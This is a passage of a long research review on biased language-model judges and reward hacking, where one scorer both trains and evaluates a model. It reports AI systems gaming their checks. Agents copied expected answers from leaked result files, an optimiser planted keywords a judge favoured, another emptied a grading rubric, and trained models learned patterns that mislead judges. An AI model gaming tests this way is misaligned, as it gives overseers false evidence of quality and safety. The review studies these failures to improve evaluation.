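| A | 2 | 2, 2, 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean ranks A above B because one model greatly overrates A, while the two cautious rules rank B above A. But all three rules rank C first because every model overrates it.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In some runs they also reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never declined with more candidates under the cautious rules, but averaging the ensemble's scores led to a decline when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30%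 with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

These results probably overstate how well ensembles work, because the gold model's errors again counted as correct. The five reward models also started from the same pretrained language model.

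In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether that common starting point matters. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. For chat and summarisation, they fine-tuned on human preferences. Within each size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of several outputs, the others from its pretraining run rated its choice higher than reward models from other runs did. For both chat and summarisation, two reward models from different runs chose different outputs from a set of 16 more than half the time.

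Some of a reward model's error therefore comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning again with a new seed doesn't remove that error. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs did better. In best-of-N selection of summaries with the largest reward models, the summary chosen by a mixed ensemble beat the system's summary without selection 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for an average single model.

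A larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data scored those wins. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that it might overstate the gains, so they also used PaLM 2, a general language model, as a judge. Ensembles also did better in PaLM 2's ratings, but after reinforcement learning those ratings showed more cases than the T5 scores had in which further optimisation made the outputs worse.

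Even the mixed ensembles rewarded some bad habits. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were in list format, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy instead learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which leave less room for error. All members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so penalising disagreement between them would have done little to stop the problem.

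Training on an ensemble also leaves fewer scorers for independent checks. If five scorers are used to train a model, none of them can serve as a held-out measure of its improvement.

### How much error averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the mean of J judges. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between the judges' errors is ρ, the error of their mean has variance

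σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

As J grows, the error variance of the judges' mean score approaches ρσ², and adding more judges cannot reduce it below that. In the earlier example of sixteen candidates, suppose five judges have errors with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Selecting by their mean score lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.6. Compared with using a single judge, the winner's quality rises slightly, from 1.25 to 1.40 above average, and the overstatement falls considerably, from 1.25 to 0.84.

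Afrin and Shihab found a similar pattern when they used up to five judges to choose among 32 answers to school maths problems. These problems have known answers, so the experiment needed no gold model. Choosing by the mean score of five judges gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single judge's score (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's score by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139).

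None of five alternatives to the mean score, including the lowest score and a variance penalty, reliably selected better answers. This result doesn't support the cautious rules that worked well for Coste and colleagues. However, the test used 120 problems, and the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for one rule.

They also prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone. Suppose every judge scores long answers 5 points too high. The scores would be the same if long answers deserved the extra 5 points. The judges would also disagree by the same amount in both cases, so they can agree completely and still make a large error.

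Outside evidence such as human ratings can separate the two cases, but the ratings are noisy. If researchers measure every judge's error against the same human rating, the noise in that rating enters all the errors and looks like an error the judges share. Researchers can solve this by collecting two independent ratings of each answer and measuring the errors once against each. The rating noise averages out in the covariance between the two sets of errors.

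Judges from different companies can share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second sentence related to the first. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

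independent votes. By the same formula, an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. For human annotators, the effective number of votes was between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three datasets Kohli tested.

On the first dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Better methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. But a developer usually doesn't know in advance which judge is best, and the panel did protect against a poor choice on the first dataset, where the nine judges averaged about 67.5%.

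Combining metrics gave mixed results in translation. AUTORANK, the average that WMT used for its automatic rankings, had an SPA of 0.820 in the Tower-v2 test, the same as xCOMET alone. Kovacs and colleagues used metrics to choose translations rather than evaluate them, and found better agreement with human judgement when they used a group of metrics than when they used a single one.

### Correcting the training metric

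Pombal and colleagues designed MINTADJUST to estimate what the training metric's score would have been without interference. It needs no human ratings. In their main test, the metric to correct was COMET, and the method had four steps:

1. Collect translations from a system that didn't use COMET to choose its output. They used Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
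3. Train a regression model, here 1,000 shallow decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. Score every competing system's translations with the other four metrics, and use the predicted COMET scores to rank the systems.

For example, COMET might score a translation 0.88 when the other four scores normally correspond to a COMET score of 0.84. MINTADJUST would then use 0.84.

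The table compares it with uncorrected COMET and with a plain average of the input metrics, computed after putting their segment scores on a common scale. In the last three rows, reference-based metrics replace the four input metrics.

| Method | SPA, Tower-v2 against all systems | SPA, Tower-v2 against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| Plain average of the four metrics | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
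| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| Plain average, reference-based metrics | 0.8457 | – |
| MINTADJUST, reference-based metrics | 0.8512 | – |
| The same, trained on many systems | 0.8656 | – |

With the original inputs, the average improvement over COMET is a negligible 0.0001, but the changes for individual language pairs are larger. SPA rose from 0.55 to 0.60 for English to Japanese and fell from 0.81 to 0.72 for English to Ukrainian. Among the strong systems, more than half of the small gain came from Japanese to Chinese, where SPA rose from 0.22 to 0.27 but the ranking was still mostly wrong. The correction made no difference among strong systems for English to Chinese, where people had preferred GPT-4 to Tower-v2.

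Using reference-based metrics as inputs helped more, but a plain average of those metrics achieved most of the improvement. The choice of metrics therefore seems to matter more than the regression. Pombal and colleagues also compared many combinations on the same human ratings, so the best result probably owes something to luck. All the tests concern one tuned system, Tower-v2.

MINTADJUST can remove an error specific to COMET. If the other metrics share the error, their scores rise too, and so does the prediction. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the input metrics are biased and hope that using many of them will dilute each one's bias. The method also removes any real improvement that COMET detects and the other metrics miss.

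### Adding a metric to a small human sample

A developer can instead have people rate a random sample of the tuned system's outputs and use the metric only to reduce chance error in the result. Let ȳ be the average human rating in the sample. Let ḡ(sample) be the metric's average on the same outputs and ḡ(all) its average on the whole test set. The estimate of average quality is

ȳ + λ [ḡ(all) − ḡ(sample)],

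where λ sets how much weight the metric gets.

Suppose the test set has 10,000 translations and people rate 400 of them, with an average of 80.0 out of 100. The metric averages 88.5 on those 400 and 88.0 on all 10,000, which suggests that the sample came out slightly better than the test set as a whole. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is

80.0 + 0.8 × (88.0 − 88.5) = 79.6.

If the metric overrated every translation by a further 10 points, its averages would be 98.5 and 98.0, and the estimate would still be 79.6. In expectation, the metric's average on a random sample equals its average on the full set, so the correction averages zero for any fixed λ, and the expected estimate equals the average human rating of the full set. This holds even if the metric was the training reward, has drifted badly, or overrates some outputs much more than others.

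Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, introduced this estimate to language evaluation. Statisticians call the metric a control variate, a quantity whose known average helps correct for an unrepresentative sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a broader framework that also gives valid confidence intervals for medians and regression coefficients, with no assumptions about the predictor. For an average, their original method amounts to setting λ = 1, which can be worse than using the human ratings alone if the metric is poor. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, giving a useless metric a weight near zero, and reports that the result is essentially never worse than either alternative. Choosing λ this way introduces a small bias, but Chaganty and colleagues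 show that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n ratings, faster than the random error.

### How many ratings the metric saves

With n human ratings and a well-chosen λ, Chaganty and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

(1/n) [σ_f² (1 − ρ²) + σ_a²],

where σ_f² is the variance in true quality between outputs, σ_a² is the noise variance of a single human rating, and ρ is the metric's correlation with true quality. Without the metric, the variance is (σ_f² + σ_a²)/n. Dividing the first by the second gives 1 − r², where r is the metric's correlation with single human ratings. The metric therefore saves a share r² of the ratings.

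If r is 0.6 in the example, using the metric reduces the number of ratings needed by 36%, so the 400 ratings are as informative as 625 would be without it. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error falls from 1.0 to about 0.8.

Chaganty and colleagues measured savings of only 7–13% in human ratings for summarisation and question answering. BLEU, ROUGE and the other metrics they used predate learned scorers, and their correlations with human ratings were as low as 0.31 for one question-answering system. They also prove that no unbiased estimate can do better without further assumptions. Even a perfect metric can't remove the raters' noise, so it saves only half the ratings if that noise varies as much as true quality does.

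Current scorers should save more human ratings. In the 2026 WMT results, score differences between two translations of the same source had a correlation with human rating differences of 0.61 for COMET22 and 0.736 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. This is the relevant correlation for comparing a tuned system with its predecessor, and squaring it gives savings of 37% and 54%. The savings are probably smaller for two versions of one system, because their outputs differ less, and metric drift may reduce them further. Kohli also cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and coauthors that correcting a judge can save at most half the ratings if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

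The metric must score many more outputs than people rate. If it scores only the 400 rated translations, ḡ(all) equals ḡ(sample), so the correction is always zero.

Even without any saving, a human sample of 400 ratings would take under four hours at ESA's 34 seconds per paragraph. Rating both the tuned system and its predecessor would take under eight hours.

### Why old ratings don't work

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the guarantee requires the predictions to be independent of the ratings used for correction. If a developer had trained the metric on the same 400 ratings and it reproduced them exactly, ȳ would equal ḡ(sample), and with λ = 1 the estimate would be ḡ(all), the metric's uncorrected average. A developer with too few ratings to keep some separate can use the method Zrnic and Candès describe in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which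 trains the predictor and corrects its bias with one set of ratings. They found it consistently more powerful than setting part of the ratings aside for training.

The ratings must also come from the tuned system's own outputs. Existing ratings of its predecessor may not be a reliable substitute, because tuning may have changed the metric's errors. For example, suppose that before tuning, a judge that marks answers as right or wrong accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Half of the system's answers are right, so the judge accepts 55% of them. After tuning, half are still right, but the system has learned to write more convincing wrong answers, and the judge accepts 40% of those. Its acceptance rate across all answers rises to 65%.

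A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, subtracts the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers and divides by the difference between its two acceptance rates. With the old rates, this gives

(0.65 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.64.

The corrected accuracy appears to have risen from 50% to 64%. The raw score showed a false gain of 10 points, and the outdated correction increased that false gain to 14.

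*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real comparisons of two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval well below zero. PPI++ with separate labelled answers for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. The 95% interval, 5.9 to 23.7, just missed the true value of 4.8.

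An unbiased estimate is right on average over many samples, but the estimate from a single sample can still be far off. The judge was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the judge's scores could do little to correct an unlucky sample. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ a lot between models.

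For a tuned system, the safest order is to finish training, choose the final version, draw a random sample of its outputs and only then collect the ratings.

### Ranking the remedies by what they remove

In the example of sixteen candidates, suppose half of the training scorer's error variance comes from error it shares with other scorers, a quarter from its own bias and a quarter from scoring noise. The winner's true quality is 1.25 above average, and its original score is 2.50 above.

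| Evaluation of the winner | Scoring noise | Training scorer's own bias | Error shared by scorers | Average reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | Remains | Remains | Remains | 2.50 |
| New scores from the same scorer | Gone | Remains | Remains | 2.19 |
| New scores from a panel of five that includes it | Gone | One fifth remains | Remains | 1.94 |
| Held-out scorer, or a panel of them | Gone | Gone | Remains | 1.87 |
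| Random, fresh human sample, with or without a metric | Gone | Gone | Gone | 1.25 |

MINTADJUST belongs in the same group as the held-out scorers if it has enough input metrics for their separate errors to average out. With few inputs, it is less predictable. Adding held-out scorers to a panel makes the panel's result less variable but doesn't bring the average below 1.87, so a large panel can give very consistent results that are still wrong.

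Human ratings contain errors, and scorers trained on them can learn the same errors. If non-expert raters and the scorer both miss a mistranslated legal term in a fluent sentence, a random sample of non-expert ratings won't reveal it. Professional translators using MQM would be more likely to catch it.

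## Studies of language-model judges that supply both reward and benchmark score

Developers of general-purpose language models also use one judge both to train a model and to test it. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, trained a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 10,000 short factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the known correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The team then tested the model on SimpleQA, a benchmark of similar questions, and used the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions to grade the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers on a second benchmark, AA-Omniscience.

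Reasoning models often do badly on factual questions because they accumulate loose associations before answering. The team's method starts some of the model's training attempts with the first few words of another model's direct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | SimpleQA (judge: GPT-4o, as in training) | AA-Omniscience (judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model before training | 18.9 | 16.1 |
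| After ordinary GRPO | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| After the new method | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Non-reasoning version of the model, no further training | 22.1 | 10.5 |

The new method gained 9.4 points on SimpleQA, graded by the training judge, GPT-4o, and 2.5 on AA-Omniscience, graded by Gemini. The difference looks like bias in GPT-4o, but the two benchmarks also ask different questions. Without any of this training, the non-reasoning version beats the reasoning model by 3.2 points on SimpleQA and trails it by 5.6 on AA-Omniscience. Learning to answer more directly could therefore help more on SimpleQA, whichever judge grades it. Regrading the SimpleQA answers with Gemini would be an easy way to separate the two explanations.

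### Grading against an answer key

In this study, GPT-4o received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and judged only whether the two answers agreed. Its instructions were to reject any answer that contradicted the correct one or offered several alternatives, so the model couldn't earn rewards by listing guesses.

A large false gain would also be easy to find. If the model had learned nothing and the whole rise from 18.9% to 28.3% came from GPT-4o accepting wrong answers, a third of the accepted answers would contradict the key. Anyone who compared 50 of them with the key should find about 17 errors, even without knowing the subject.

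Smaller errors are still possible. Mao and colleagues warn that a less capable judge may accept long, incorrect answers, which would teach the model to write longer answers. The answer key can also leak. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes contract-analysis agents that found old result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers from them. They passed all 47 test cases, compared with 68.1% in a sealed workspace.

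A language model that judges open-ended answers has no answer key to check them against, and their presentation can sway it. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes an experiment in which researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University changed the form of answers that GPT-4o had already compared. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when they rewrote answers as comprehensive lists and in 36.6% when they changed the length. A model in training can learn to write lists much more easily than to give better advice.

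A reference answer gives less protection when the judge has to compare explanations instead of short facts. One of Wahi's judges checked whether an agent's reasoning about a contract clause matched a human reviewer's. An automatic prompt optimiser found keywords that this judge favoured and wrote a prompt instructing the agent to open every explanation with them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. These figures are rough because the compliance suites, which scored reasoning this way, had at most 19 cases each. No single set that small can produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different cases.

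### Judges and their own answers

Judges may also favour answers that resemble their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave early evidence of this in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*. The judges in that study scored their own summaries above those of other writers, although people considered the summaries equally good. The judges could also often recognise their own writing, and *Manipulating self preference in LLMs* notes that better recognition correlated with stronger self-preference.

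A judge may not need to recognise its own output to favour it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that a judge in effect answers the question itself and checks whether the other answer agrees. Two runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the judge will often miss an error it would have made too. The Decoder reports related evidence from CAPA, a measure of how similar models' errors are. Judges tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own.

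A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times.

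They subtracted a baseline from pairs of answers by two other models, with one answer designated as the target:

self-preference = share of pairs where the judge chose its own answer twice − share of baseline pairs where it chose the target twice.

| Judge | Own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
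| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. The results show no clear trend in bias as capability increases, although Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) took the study to mean that greater capability may make a judge more biased. Of the thirteen models that could identify a much better answer at least 80% of the time, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured others', and three were close to neutral.

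Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their definition includes every baseline pair twice, with each answer as the target once, so a preference for long answers cancels out and the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. A judge that both prefers and writes long answers will therefore choose its own more often and appear to favour itself. A better control would be how often other judges chose LongCat's answers in the same pairs.

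It's also uncertain whether the answers were equally good. The two scoring models' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.66. On deliberately difficult cases, the method agreed with three human experts 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equal. Some of the measured self-preference could therefore reflect real differences in quality that GPT-5 and Gemini missed.

Garg (2026) ran a much smaller study, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, in which models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. This doesn't conflict with Yang and colleagues' results, which differ widely between judges. A developer will have to test a particular judge to find out how biased it is.

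### Models trained on a judge's writing

A judge's fixed preference for one model's style matters less when the judge compares a system before and after training, because the preference can cancel out. It becomes a problem if training changes the system's style. This can easily happen when developers train a small model on text written by a large one, then use the large model or a related model to grade the result.

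Dawei Li and coauthors (2025) named this problem preference leakage. According to Tech Times, the judge may be the same model that wrote the training data, one may descend from the other, or the two may belong to the same family. The Bilibili subtitle translator is an example of the first case, because GPT-4o both wrote its target translations and graded its output.

Li and coauthors trained small "student" models on text from different large models, then used those large models as judges. The judges tended to favour their own students. Having each judge compare the same students helps separate favouritism from quality. For example, student A might beat student B in 60% of comparisons when A's teacher is the judge, but in 45% when B's teacher is. If A were better, both judges should prefer it. The 15-point gap comes from differences in how the judges score, and neither figure is a reliable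 measure of quality.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) also reports that the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training both influence how strongly it favours its own answers. A developer who chooses a judge from a different company may therefore still miss a connection, because both models may have learned from the same synthetic data. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

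### Choosing among answers to one prompt

In Landesberg's best-of-N test, GPT-5's weak point as a judge was ranking answers to the same prompt. It picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

This weakness matters for reinforcement learning too. Each score can be written as

S = μ + e,

where μ is the judge's average score for answers to the prompt and e is the particular answer's difference from that average. GRPO's subtraction of the group average removes μ, so the model learns only from e, and a judge's ability to recognise difficult prompts contributes nothing. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

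Some of the weakness comes from asking for separate scores. Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare the answers in 7,000 pairs directly, and the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. GPT-5 achieved 21.1% of the improvement that always choosing the better answer would give when it scored answers separately, and 61.2% when it compared them directly. Both figures include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the result.

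The direct comparisons seem to have recovered real information. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had scored both answers the same although the reference preferred one. When it compared these answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and 78.5% of its choices matched the reference. However, the improvement did not appear in every test with four answers and a limited number of judge calls. Landesberg tested a fixed judge on existing answers, so the results don't show whether direct comparisons would still work after a model had trained on them.

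### What reward-model benchmarks predict

A reward-model benchmark tests a scorer before anyone trains on it. Typically, each item contains a prompt, a better answer and one or more worse ones, and the result is how often the scorer ranks the better answer first. Frick and coauthors (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, investigated which of these benchmarks predict the quality of the trained model. They tuned language models with different reward models and put the tuned models on Chatbot Arena, where people voted for the answers they preferred. This design deserves more weight than a comparison between two scorers because people made the final judgment.

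*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) usually tests whether a scorer can find the one good answer among four. Its results predicted performance in best-of-N selection well, but predicted performance in reinforcement learning less reliably. In reinforcement learning, the trained model could also do badly if it and the reward model came from different base models. A scorer that shares the trained model's base model may therefore be a good choice for supplying the reward but a poor choice for evaluation.

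In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and coauthors (2025) prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model very slowly if it gives that model's likely answers nearly the same reward.

Take a model that produces two answers, each with probability 1/2. The slope that pushes it toward the first is

1/2 × 1/2 × (r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. A perfect scorer that puts the better answer ahead by 0.01 gives a slope of 0.0025. Another scorer ranks the better answer first on only 80% of prompts but always separates the two by 0.5. Its average slope toward the better answer is 0.25 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.075, which is 30 times steeper. For a short training run, the less accurate scorer could easily produce the better model.

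GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which compensates for a small spread but not for exact ties. The spread also depends on the model being trained, so a scorer that works well for one model may barely improve another. This makes it hard to predict a training result from a single accuracy figure. A benchmark also uses answers that existed before training, so its results are weak evidence of how the scorer will handle the unusual answers that the model may learn to write later.

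### What an optimiser does to a judge's bias

Wahi argues that a biased judge is more dangerous inside an optimisation loop than in a single evaluation, where it produces a wrong number. In a loop, the judge's bias determines which changes the optimiser keeps, and the errors accumulate.

Wahi's evidence comes from several months of running systems in which one language model rewrote instructions and kept the versions that scored best. In one case, an agreement lacked its required tax clauses, but a data-processing bug labelled it compliant. An agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the faulty label and marked the agent wrong, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In an ordinary evaluation, the bug would have lowered the agent's score but left its instructions unchanged.

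Another optimiser, meant to improve a judge of code quality, replaced the judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for each one. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, because human ratings were closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the original judge often gave. The system promoted the empty rubric as the best version until a person noticed.

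Scoring noise mostly cancels over a long reinforcement learning run, so Wahi goes too far in claiming that optimisation never averages out a judge's errors. But Wahi's loops kept a change if it did at least as well as before on a few dozen cases or fewer, so lucky results could survive along with biased ones.

To guard against such failures, Wahi gives fixed rules priority over the judge. For example, a change that breaks the output format fails automatically. Over about 50 rounds, the rules rejected or reversed 13 changes. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score suggests cheating. These measures would have caught the empty rubric and the copied answers, but probably not the favoured keywords, because adding a standard opening to an explanation breaks no formal rule.

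The largest test suite had 100 cases, with 19 held out. One optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the cases it used and 10.5 points on the held-out cases, which Wahi considers good evidence that the improvement generalised. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases. More importantly, the same judge graded both sets, so a phrase that it scores highly regardless of quality would raise both pass rates.

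### Tracking the gap between two judges

In reinforcement learning for open-ended tasks, the judge often marks an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and the reward is the weighted share that it considers satisfied. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same split of a score into quality, bias B and noise as in the theory above. It defines reward hacking as

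dE[B]/dt > 0,

so that the average bias in the model's favour grows during training. This fits the problem well, but nobody can observe B directly.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an indirect measure in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another family score the same new answers every 20 training steps. The researchers also record the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects. They look for a growing gap between the two judges' scores, because the gap would stay the same if one judge were just harsher by a constant amount. As with any held-out scorer, the comparison can't reveal errors that both judges share.

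*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter reference, in which a criterion counts as satisfied only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree that it is. This prevents one lenient judge from approving a bad answer by itself. The main experiment trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B with identical settings except for the training judge, which is a good way to compare training judges.

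The researchers treat any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward as reward hacking, but a panel that credits a criterion only when all three judges agree can produce a gap without any hacking. If each judge independently detects 90% of the criteria that an answer satisfies, all three will agree on only 73% of them. Suppose the training judge also detects 90%, and no judge accepts an unsatisfied criterion. An answer that satisfies half the criteria then scores 45% from the training judge and 36% from the panel. If the model improves until its answers satisfy 70%, the scores rise to 63% and 51%, and the gap grows from 9 to 12 points through real improvement alone. A small increase in the gap is therefore weak evidence of hacking unless the researchers know how often each judge makes mistakes.

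### Changing the judge

The easiest change is to keep the judge and alter its instructions. Wahi tried over six rounds to make a code-quality judge agree with reference scores for 54 repositories. Stricter definitions and extra rules did not improve agreement. Asking for the explanation before the score raised exact agreement from 42.6% in the previous round to 51.9%. Agreement had been 46.3% with the original instructions, so the overall gain was only three repositories. The reference scores for 39 of the 54 came from a language model that Wahi's team had adjusted to match human ratings.

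Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take a majority vote. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% across the four models they tested. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average drop for the other three was less than 20%. The method requires no retraining and seems worth using, but it leaves most of the bias in place.

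Choosing a judge from another family removes the most obvious connection, but a model's family does not reliably predict its bias. In Yang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3.2 strongly favoured its own answers, but the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324 hardly did. Landesberg repeated the best-of-N test on 500 prompts with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The test showed the same general weakness in choosing among answers to one prompt. Kohli's nine judges shared many errors even though they came from seven families.

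A stronger judge can produce a better model and still be open to manipulation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored considerably higher with a separate "gold-standard" judge. They did so only when the training judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning and used enough reasoning themselves. Because the two judges were related, a high score from the gold-standard judge is weaker evidence than one from an independent judge would be.

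With enough training, Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, also learned patterns that misled much stronger judges, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so greater capability alone did not make these judges safe to use as graders. Both come from OpenAI, however, and their shared weakness may partly come from shared training. Scoring the same outputs with judges from several other companies would test how widely the patterns work, and human ratings would show whether the answers had improved at all.

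## What follows for tests of a model's alignment

Developers also use language-model judges to test whether a model is honest, avoids causing harm, or follows a written specification. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are two such specifications, and each describes in detail how the company wants its models to behave. A judge receives the specification, or one rule from it, and a model's response, then decides whether the response complies.

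During training, a judge's verdict on whether an answer follows the developer's written specification can serve as the reward or decide which examples to keep. When the developer later wants to show that the finished model follows the specification, the obvious tool is a judge given the same document. Suppose the specification asks for honest statements of uncertainty, and the judge accepts any answer that contains "I may be wrong". Training will make the phrase common and raise measured compliance, even if the model is as overconfident as before.

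### Who graded, and with what instructions

An early version of this kind of training used separate graders for the final evaluation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model compare two responses to a harmful prompt and pick the better one by one principle drawn at random from 16. They trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it as the reward. For the evaluation, crowdworkers who had no part in the harmlessness reward talked to the models and chose between their responses. They judged the new models less harmful than models trained on human feedback alone. Bai and colleagues also noticed signs of over-training. Some models answered most harmful prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

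The workers' instructions influenced this result. Earlier workers had tended to reward evasive answers, but the new workers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless. Models trained on the earlier comparisons did worse late in training, probably because they had become more evasive. The new instructions revealed the evasiveness that the old ones had encouraged, but they also favoured the new method, which aimed to avoid evasion.

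Other methods can use the same scorer at more than one stage of training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. A reward model filters the training examples, and often a reward model also provides the reward in a final round of reinforcement learning. If a developer uses the same reward model for both and then reports its scores, those scores are not independent evidence of the model's alignment.

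*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's set of 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of its Model Spec. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the whole Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric for that prompt. It scores each response five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

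The highest score therefore went to the model that did the grading. That model may have deserved its score, but self-preference could also have raised it. Regrading the same responses with another company's model would be a simple test. The post does not discuss whether GPT-5 Thinking also supplied rewards or filtered data for the later models. Guo and Wolfe do point out that some improvement is expected because the specification has changed since the older models were trained. They checked the rubrics on hypothetical responses that people had labelled as compliant or not. This check is useful, but a trained model may behave in ways that nobody thought to include in those responses.

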